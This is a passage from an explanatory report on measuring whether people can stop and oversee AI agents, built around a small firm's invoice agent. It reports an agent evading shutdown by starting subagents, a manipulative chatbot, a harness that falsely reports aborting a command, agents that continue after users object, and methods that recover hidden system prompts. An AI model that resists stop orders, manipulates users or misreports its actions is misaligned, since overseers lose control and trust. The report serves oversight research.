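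The definition gives a verdict of yes or no. One could extend it to degrees, although Carey and Everitt don't do so. Let v be the probability that the owner orders a stop in a bad run, q the probability that the agent then stops, and c the cost of stopping it. If she never interrupts a good run, and half of the runs are bad again, the average value of a run in euros is

50 − 150(1 − qv) − 0.5cqv

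With c = 0 and both probabilities at 0.9, the average is 21.50 euros. If the agent obeys 99% of the time but the owner notices only half of the bad runs, the average falls to a loss of 25.75 euros, so the added obedience doesn't make up for the bad runs the owner misses. A moderate failure of caution may be tolerable, since the average is still 5.30 euros when stopping costs 40 euros and both probabilities are 0.9.

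Carey and Everitt insist on certainty because, for any lapse, however rare, there is a loss large enough to outweigh the benefits. In this example, when stopping is free, the owner breaks even at a qv of two-thirds if a bad run costs 300 euros, but at about 0.997 if it costs 30,000 euros. They also prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A graded score needs an upper limit on the possible loss, which is easier to set for a bank account with a spending cap than for an agent with access to a firm's whole network.

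An agent can produce good results without giving anyone this kind of control. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what he asks, but it has worked out what he values and so stops whenever stopping is better for him. They call this stopping behaviour shutdown alignment, and it resembles the view of control as agreement with the principal's preferences. The chatbot serves the user well unless he wants it to obey him.

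Building an agent that meets the definition is also hard. Utility indifference, an older proposal, gives the agent a compensating reward for a shutdown so that it has no reason to avoid the request. But such an agent plans as if no request will come, and may start subagents that keep running after it shuts down. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes their three conditions as constraints. To apply it directly, a developer would need to know the human's true values, because vigilance and caution both depend on U, and a developer who knew those values would have much less need for a stop order.

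### Control through reasons and responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep such control without a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, since a person whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on may have no useful information and no real choice. Even someone with more influence may lack control if they can't respond properly in the circumstances or don't understand what the system can do.

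Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza and has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) requires that person to be knowledgeable and able to act, and to understand that others may hold them morally responsible.

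Tracking is the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control in engineering, which is mainly a causal relation between controller and system. The invoice agent tracks one of the owner's reasons if it holds back a payment when she has grounds to dispute the bill and releases it when the dispute ends. It can do this while she is asleep and unable to intervene. An agent could also have an excellent stop button and respond to none of her reasons. Meaningful human control is therefore broader than the power to override, and an agent could satisfy much of it without a stop button.

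Tracking comes in degrees, so it looks measurable. An evaluator could prepare pairs of invoices that differ in one respect the owner cares about, such as whether the bill is in dispute, and count how often the agent treats the two differently. She could do the same with differences that shouldn't matter, such as the font. But she would first have to decide whose reasons to test, because the people in the chain may have different ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons, those closest to the operation, perfectly while failing to track distal ones. For example, the agent might pay every bill on the day the bookkeeper asks while running down the cash the owner needs for wages.

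Most attempts to measure the conditions concern cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes a version of tracking that separates a driver's reasons into moral (obeying the rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). If the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way the driver finds smooth. A later study applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the study's method locates failures, such as gaps between what users expect and what the car does, but doesn't produce a compliance score.

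Calvert reports a score for tracing, from a model that goes through the people involved with an automated car and estimates how far each can exert meaningful control. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four properties that developers can design for. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A firm that blames its bookkeeper for payments she had no power to stop would not satisfy this property, no matter who its log lists as the approver.

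*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the idea in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people each drove eight times with automated steering on a two-way road. In every drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In half of the drives, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other half, the automation gave way once the driver pushed hard enough. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about control, understanding and responsibility.

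The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. This links a force that a sensor can record to something close to tracking. Drivers also reported less control when the car resisted them. However, the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The ratings also measure how much control people felt they had, and a driver who has never needed to take over may mistakenly feel fully in control.

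### Time, irreversible effects and attention

Suppose the invoice agent makes a payment every two seconds, and the owner needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and order a stop. Ten more payments go out even if the agent halts as soon as it receives the order. Cheng and colleagues count turns of conversation, which may last a second or an hour. Carey and Everitt's model includes a request and a response but doesn't represent the time between them. It includes the ten payments in the value of the outcome, which shows the owner that she lost money but not that a faster warning would have saved it. Tracking and tracing also set no deadline, although George and colleagues' drivers faced one. Stopping times account for the delay directly by treating the moment of the halt as a random quantity.

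The definitions differ in how they treat irreversible effects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a user who rejects four bad texts and accepts the fifth loses only time. Four wrong payments would already have cost the firm money. Control theory can represent that loss if the state includes the bank balance, but the states in these experiments are only texts and images. Carey and Everitt's caution condition depends on net value, not on whether effects can be reversed. If the agent has saved the owner 1,000 euros and irrecoverably misspent 400, shutting it down leaves her 600 euros ahead, so the agent counts as cautious even though she can't get the 400 back. For meaningful human control, an irreversible effect matters only as a reason that the system should respond to, and the two conditions don't set how much weight it should have.

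The human's attention is the hardest part of override to capture in a formal definition. Cheng and colleagues replace the user with random requests and automatic feedback, so nobody has to notice anything. Carey and Everitt require vigilance but can only point to methods that might encourage it, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human. The literature on meaningful human control gives more weight to human limits. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists short decision times, incomplete information and a tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective because the system works at a pace and scale beyond human ability. Neither condition quantifies these limits, but the simulator study suggests a way to measure them.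 An evaluator can plant errors in an agent's work without warning and count how many the owner catches before they take effect.

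## Measuring whether people can in fact stop an agent

Planting errors in an agent's work tests its supervisor, but not what the software does when she orders a stop. Her ability to override the agent also depends on which running processes the stop command halts (reach), how long they take to halt (latency), how often the model complies when the harness lets it decide (obedience), how much of the work she can undo (reversibility), and who may give the order (authority). A tester can measure each separately.

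### After the stop command

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program, while a harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. The harness exited only after about 30 seconds, with the code that programs use to report success. This happened in all three trials. A tester who timed only the abort message would have recorded almost no latency, even though the process kept running for about 30 seconds.

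The paper breaks a stop into guarantees that a tester can check one at a time. Once the harness accepts a stop, no tool may start, no new request may go to the model, and subagents must stop. The harness must also withdraw any open approval prompts. Otherwise, if the owner stops the invoice agent while a payment is waiting for approval, a colleague could later click "approve" on the leftover prompt and still send the money.

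The result of a stop test can depend on when the stop order arrives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing in every phase of a run, such as while the model is writing, while a tool is working or while the harness waits to retry a failed request. Some faults appear only when two events happen at almost the same time, so it recommends repeating the test thirty times in the most delicate phases. Checking for a stop order once per step adds little overhead, but a tool call can still run between checks. Checking before every tool call and model request prevents this.

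Suppose the owner of the small firm presses stop during a run. The main agent finishes its current call and starts no others, but the subagent makes eight more reads, which take three seconds each.

| Part | What the tester measures | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | processes that start nothing new after the stop | 1 of 2 |
| Latency | time and calls until everything is idle | 24 seconds, with 8 new calls and 1 already in progress |
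| Obedience | share of stop messages that the model follows | unknown after a single stop |
| Reversibility | changes the owner can undo, and what she loses for good | all ledger edits, no payments |
| Authority | who may order a stop, and when they are available | the owner, in office hours |

The subagent may have stopped because the order reached it late, or because it had run out of documents. To find out which, the tester can repeat the test with 80 documents waiting. If the subagent stops after eight again, the order reaches it with a delay, and if it reads all 80, the order doesn't reach it at all. The owner couldn't tell which from her log, because it leaves out the subagent's calls and would show only the main agent finishing one call.

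Latency should be measured in both seconds and calls. If the vendor makes the subagent 2.5 times as fast, it can make 20 reads in the same 24 seconds instead of eight, so a limit in seconds becomes weaker without anyone changing it. A limit in calls is weak for a different reason, which is that calls differ in importance. Eight extra reads do almost no harm, but if the one call in progress is a payment of 4,000 euros, finishing it may be the mistake the owner wanted to prevent.

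### Obedience, undoing and authority

A harness can enforce a stop by refusing to carry out any more calls, whatever the model requests. When the order reaches the model as a message, the agent stops only if the model obeys. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sets out a way to measure whether it does. An agent starts a harmless task with several steps and receives an order to halt after its first or second command. The order arrives either as a message in the conversation or as part of the output of the agent's last command. Control runs omit the order to confirm that the agent would otherwise have finished the task.

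The test records whether the agent stopped, whether its final message mentioned the order, and how many more commands it ran. The message may not match the behavior, since an agent might write that it is stopping and then run three more commands. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024, but testers can apply the same design to newer models. They will need many trials, because an agent that disobeys 3% of stop orders still has about a 5% chance of obeying 100 in a row. A perfect score over 100 trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

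Incident reports suggest that disobedience is a practical problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents by whether someone noticed the error, had a chance to intervene, regained control and could undo the damage. Among incidents with less autonomous systems, 42 involved a failure to intervene in time. In 25 of these, the agent continued or escalated although the user had objected.

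Often the owner wants to correct the agent without ending the run, and an agent that halts whenever it is told to could still handle a changed instruction badly. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, grades interventions from a temporary pause, through taking over the work in detail, to temporarily changing the system's data or thresholds. The owner might pause payments but let the agent keep reading data, or lower the amount above which it must ask her. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests such corrections on web-browsing agents. Its benchmark interrupts long tasks with messages that add to, revise or withdraw an instruction, and measures whether the agent adapts and how efficiently.

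The changes that remain after a stop depend partly on how the system treats unfinished work. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and noted that a system may abort immediately, finish its current step or roll back what it has just done. A tester can check a rollback by copying the ledger before the run, ordering the undo afterwards and comparing the restored ledger with the copy. Suppose the invoice agent has made 12 ledger edits and three payments of 400 euros before it halts. The owner can undo the edits, which are 80% of the 15 changes, but not the payments, so she has lost 1,200 euros. The tester should therefore report the sum lost alongside the percentage. Changes also become harder to reverse with time. If her accountant has already filed a tax return based on the wrong ledger, restoring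 the ledger won't correct the return.

A working stop mechanism doesn't help if the person who sees the problem isn't allowed to use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded incidents and found a stop in 241. In another 632, a stop was possible but absent. What was missing was legal or institutional authority in 506 of those cases and technology in only 126. These figures depend partly on how the researchers classified incidents, and incidents that someone stops quickly may never be recorded, so they don't show how often agents in general lack an effective stop. They do suggest that testing only the mechanism would miss a common cause of failure.

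In the small firm, the bookkeeper might spot a duplicate payment at seven in the evening, but only the owner's account can stop the agent. A simple measure is the share of the agent's running time when someone with authority to stop it is available. If the agent runs around the clock and the owner is available for 45 hours a week, that share is 45 of 168 hours, or 27%.

### Telling bad actions from good ones

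Counts of interruptions in usage data include only the problems that someone noticed. To measure how well a supervisor notices them, a tester needs to know which actions were bad. Signal detection theory then uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of bad actions that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that she flags by mistake. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

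where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If the owner has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, then d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A d′ of zero would mean that she flags good and bad actions equally often. The formula assumes that her level of suspicion follows a normal curve for good actions and another of the same width for bad ones. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

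Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are bad. At these rates, she stops 12 of them and also 98 good ones, so nearly nine in ten of her interventions are unnecessary. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good actions from bad, d′ stays at 1.5. When her false-alarm rate rises to 0.3, her hit rate rises to about 0.84, so she stops about 17 bad actions and 294 good ones. Her score would still improve on a test that contained only planted errors.

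*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) may have recorded a shift of this sort. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for one when they supervised an agent. They avoided them mainly through caution, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. This could also end tasks that were going well. Their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

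### Experiments with people who supervise agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person can edit its plan, take over or approve its actions. Each study had 12 participants. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

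The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart mostly showed that process.

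For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. New participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. With the original display, the hit rate was 0.54, the false-alarm rate was 0.08 and d′ was about 1.5, much like the owner's. The new display produced no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite, so a tester would need more trials or a statistical correction.

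The new display reduced the average time participants took when they caught a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. When they missed one, it raised their confidence in their judgement from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. All of the participants worked for a large technology company. The agent had already finished, so the study measured their ability to find errors but not to stop an agent in time.

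People who supervise coding agents can be as confident in incorrect work as in correct work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

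They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence would therefore be a poor substitute for a hit rate. The hit rate varied widely with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a supervisor's score means little without a description of the planted errors.

Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because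 the 11 cases came from only six people.

### From noticing to stopping

A person who notices a bad action still has to decide to intervene, and the stop has to take effect in time. Suppose the owner notices 60% of the invoice agent's bad actions, would intervene in 90% of cases, and would be in time in 95%. Multiplying these figures gives

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

so nearly half of the bad actions would go through, even though two of the three figures look very good.

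The multiplication is exact if the tester measures each step only in cases that got through the previous one. If the three figures come from separate tests, the result is reliable only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful. For example, a duplicate bill for a large sum is easier to notice and to decide about than a small irregularity. Careful checking may also use up the time in which a stop would help. In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. If the code had gone live after eight minutes, many of the successful checks would have come too late.

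With these three figures, the true result must lie between 0.45 and 0.60, which limits the error from assuming independence. The result is 0.45 if the failures never coincide, so that 40%, 10% and 5% of bad actions get through for separate reasons. It rises to 0.60 if all the other failures fall on actions that the owner misses anyway. If stops took effect in time in only half of cases, the range would be 0 to 0.5. The assumption of independence therefore matters most when several steps are weak.

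Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case step by step, which avoids the problem. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, participants went beyond the automatic checks. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task, and in 35 that check produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and two more cases were fixed in other ways. The largest drop came when participants had to decide what to check. In 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

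*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people intervened to correct errors, but also to help an agent that had trouble with a web page, or because they realised only while watching that they had a preference, such as a particular brand of toothpaste. A tester who counted every intervention as a detected error would therefore overestimate the hit rate. The paper also identifies four patterns of behaviour, including hands-on and hands-off users, so if the average intervention rate were 0.9, few users might have a rate close to it.

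### Speed, habit and lost skill

Research on automated driving has measured how quickly people can take over when prompted. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive in a simulator and resume control on request, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the system and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many involving more urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

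At one call every two seconds, an agent would make three calls in 6.1 seconds. But takeover times from cars probably underestimate how long people would need to take over from most agents. These drivers received a signal, whereas the owner of an invoice agent may have to discover the problem herself. Holding a steering wheel is also easier than understanding what an agent has done to a ledger.

People can also rely on a warning system so much that they stop checking for problems themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that flagged events needing a response. When the computer did not flag an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups had the same instruments.

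Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes operators' ability to intervene. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may therefore no longer be practiced at running it. Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

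Monitoring doesn't preserve these skills, and people do it badly. Drawing on earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can pay effective visual attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing them. Some agents have a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise directly on sensitive websites, but a user who is present may not be paying attention either.

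The argument concerned power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, and was not an experiment on how fast skill declines. Parts of it apply quite directly to agents. If the bookkeeper reconciled accounts by hand for ten years, she may easily catch the invoice agent's mistakes in its first month. After three years of watching it she may catch fewer, and a successor who never did the work may catch fewer still. A hit rate from the first month would then overstate the firm's control, so testers should repeat the measurement. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The bookkeeper could reconcile one supplier's account a week without the agent.

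Better monitoring would also have limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing overall patterns catches some harms too late. It proposes that the principal do more of the work before and after the run, first setting rules and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back, then inspecting the results and revising the rules. This makes part of override easier to test. If any change to a supplier's bank details must go to the owner, a tester can plant 50 such changes and count how many reach her.

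### What laws and standards require

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective only if the supervisor has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Reach, latency, reversibility and authority measure aspects of her causal power, and a hit rate depends on her access to the facts. Self-control and intentions are harder to test. If the firm pays its bookkeeper per bill processed, she has a reason not to stop the agent, but an experiment that doesn't pay her per bill may not reveal this.

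Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers several of the same points for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the start of its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that only pays suppliers probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

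Article 14 sets no maximum latency, minimum hit rate or minimum obedience rate. Its only number is for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, where, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't set a standard for how well they check, and two people who both trust the system may make the same mistake.

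ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, comes closer to an engineering test. It covers how far people can observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, the time and resources that transfer takes, and how to verify it. But it is a framework, and the organisation applying it must decide how much time and resource use is acceptable.

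More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus document after a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion text on agents calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, through mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs would be responsible for reversing its effects where necessary. The text lets the organisations that deploy agents set the threshold for intervening, and gives no figure for how fast or reliable a stop must be.

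*The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 legal instruments and found a provision for halting an AI system or service in only seven. A firm that wants a numerical requirement will usually have to write its own. For the invoice agent, the owner could require that in at least 99% of stops, no process starts a new call more than one second after the stop order. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need 299 trials without a failure, spread over the situations in which the agent works.

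## When an agent's internal state can be known from outside

A stop button helps the owner of the small firm only if she can tell when to press it. She has to infer any mistaken belief from what she can see, such as her invoice agent's ledger edits and payment requests. Control theory has an exact test for whether that is possible. A system's state is observable if no other state would produce the same outputs. An observer can then work out the state by watching the outputs for long enough. If two states produce the same outputs, no amount of watching can tell them apart. (Observability is the counterpart of controllability.)

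### A room with hidden walls

Suppose a thermometer in a room shows the temperature of the air but not of the walls. Let a be the air temperature and w the wall temperature, both in degrees above the temperature outdoors. The walls are so thick that they keep their temperature, and each hour

a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.4w(t)

w(t+1) = w(t)

The output is the thermometer reading, y(t) = a(t). If the reading is 10 degrees and an hour later it is 13, the walls must be at (13 − 0.5 × 10) / 0.4 = 20 degrees. Any other wall temperature would have given a different second reading, so the state is observable.

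If perfect insulation covers the walls, 0.4 becomes 0. The readings are then 10, 5 and 2.5 whether the walls are at 20 degrees or 2, so the state is no longer observable.

For linear systems with constant coefficients, a rank test gives the same answer without any readings. Let the matrix A hold the coefficients of the two equations, and let the row C = (1, 0) pick out the air temperature as the output. The observability matrix of a two-variable system has the rows C and CA:

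| Room | C | CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare walls | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | 2 |
| Insulated walls | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

Such a system is observable if and only if this matrix has full rank, which here is 2 (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*). With insulated walls, the second row is half of the first, so the second reading adds no information. Larger systems need more rows, up to CAⁿ⁻¹ for n variables.

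The hidden variable has to influence the visible one. If the air warmed the insulated walls without the walls warming the air, the second equation would gain a term, but the rank would still be 1.

A system can pass the rank test and still be hard to observe in practice. If the coefficient were 0.001 instead of 0.4, the rank would still be 2, but an error of 0.1 degrees in the second reading would shift the estimate of the wall temperature by 100 degrees. With a coefficient of 0.4, the same error shifts it by 0.25 degrees. Engineers measure this difference with the observability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how strongly each part of the state affects the output over time. Its small eigenvalues correspond to the parts that are hard to observe.

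### A language model as a dynamical system

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to language models. They published a revised version as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). (The "feelings" are internal trajectories that a user can't observe, which fit an adapted dictionary definition of the word. Liu and colleagues add that they are not suggesting that language models are sentient.)

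A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In this account, the state x(t) is the last c tokens of text, where c is the length of the model's context window. The model φ turns this state into the output y(t) = φ(x(t)), a vector with a score for each possible next token. A selection rule π then picks the next token, u(t) = π(y(t)). The new token is added to the end of the window, the oldest drops out, and the cycle repeats.

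Liu and colleagues distinguish observability, which concerns the initial state, from reconstructibility, which concerns later states. They prove that if φ and π are deterministic, an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state from step c onwards. For example, suppose a window of four tokens starts with text the user can't see, and the model then produces "pay", "the", "bill" and "today". Each step adds a token the user can see and pushes out a hidden one, so after four steps she knows the whole window. If she could also read the starting text, she would know the state throughout.

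The two maps need to be deterministic for different reasons. If π is deterministic, an observer who sees only the scores can calculate which token entered the window. If φ is deterministic, a given text produces only one set of activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs), so anyone with the text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) can recompute them. In practice, models often pick tokens at random, weighted by their scores. A user who reads the tokens still knows the state, but the state no longer determines which token comes next.

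A model whose whole context is visible text is observable, because its internal activity can't vary while the text stays the same. This is not always true if the model passes vectors of numbers to its next step instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. They construct one whose states stay in a region where the output is always the same. The proof doesn't establish that any other particular model has this design.

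### Hidden prompts

Many providers put a system prompt, a set of instructions the user can't see, ahead of the user's text. It stays in place as the conversation grows, so the user can't wait for it to drop out of the context window. Two system prompts can produce different activations at every step but the same words.

Liu and colleagues tested how often different hidden prompts produce the same text in GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023). They combined 100 one-token hidden prompts with ordinary sentences as the user's input, and the model always picked the highest-scoring token. The largest group of hidden prompts that all produced the same text, over as many as 100 tokens, contained 35% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompts were vectors that matched no word, the figures were 70% and 15%.

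Users can learn more by choosing their input well. In a further test on GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden prompts, Liu and colleagues numerically optimised the user's input to expose differences between the prompts. The largest group that a user still couldn't tell apart shrank to 1% of the prompts, or about ten.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. A one-token system prompt is very unlike the long instructions in a commercial product, and always picking the top token discards information about the other tokens' scores. Cheng and colleagues also object that earlier control-theoretic work on generative models, some of it by members of the same group, often relies on impractical assumptions.

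### What researchers have proved since

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token in a standard transformer, the usual type of language model. Because the activations depend very smoothly on the weights, the weights that would make any two prompts' activations equal form a set with no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Random starting weights fall outside this set with probability one, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two words exactly the same internal representation.

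Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text from the activations. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed activations, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000, this takes at most 50 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would be infeasible. However, the algorithm needs the activations at every position. The activations at the last position alone determine the prompt in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient way of recovering it from them to future work.

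The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions between prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The prompts hardest to separate also moved closer together in longer contexts. This resembles the room with a coefficient of 0.001, where the information is present but a small error can hide it.

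A firm that rents a model through an API usually gets no activations. It may get the probabilities of the next token, and *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already shown that these are often enough to recover a hidden prompt approximately, and sometimes exactly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extended the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues from activations to these probabilities. Let s* be the hidden prompt and s a guess at it. The average surprise of the model's answers under the guess is

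L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

where H doesn't depend on the guess, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities under s* differ from those under s. D is zero only if the probabilities are identical, which almost surely happens only when the guess is right. With unlimited answers, the hidden prompt is therefore the one that fits best.

This is compatible with the earlier tests. Suppose the model answers "yes" 60% of the time under one hidden prompt and 70% under another. If it always gives its most likely answer, it says "yes" under both, and a user can't tell the prompts apart. If it samples answers at those probabilities, about 600 or 700 of 1,000 answers will be "yes", depending on the prompt, which is enough to tell them apart. But if the probabilities are 60% and 60.1%, the user needs roughly 920,000 answers just to estimate the share to within a tenth of a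 percentage point. The owner of the invoice agent sees each run only once.

Hu and colleagues also tried to recover prompts in practice. They prompted a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. Their method finds a vector that makes the model's answers likely, has the model put the vector into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the answers best. Given 10,000 answers, it named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Seven of the eight existing methods they tried never named the animal, and the other named it in 7 of 20 attempts. The recovered prompts had the right subject but different wording, and Hu and colleagues warn that they can contain invented details. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

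### The state of a whole agent

There is more to observe in an agent than a model and its text. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) formally describes an agent as a state space, a set of observations, an internal memory, a set of tools and a policy for choosing actions. The state space belongs to the environment, which the agent sees only in part, so a principal needs a definition of state that covers the agent itself. One option is to define the agent's state as everything within the agent and its harness that could change what it does, even if all later messages and tool results stayed the same. For example, a note the agent wrote about a bank balance would be part of its state, while the balance itself would be part of the environment.

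| Part of the state | In the invoice agent | What can break the theorem's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Context | instructions, messages and tool results | a system prompt or tool result that the owner can't see |
| Memory files | a note from last month about two suppliers | old contents stay instead of dropping out |
| Subagents' contexts | the documents the subagent has read | they are separate windows that the main log leaves out |
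| Activations | the model's numbers during one step | the model passes on vectors, or its calculations aren't deterministic |
| Pending jobs | a payment due on Friday | the job can run without a new token from the model |

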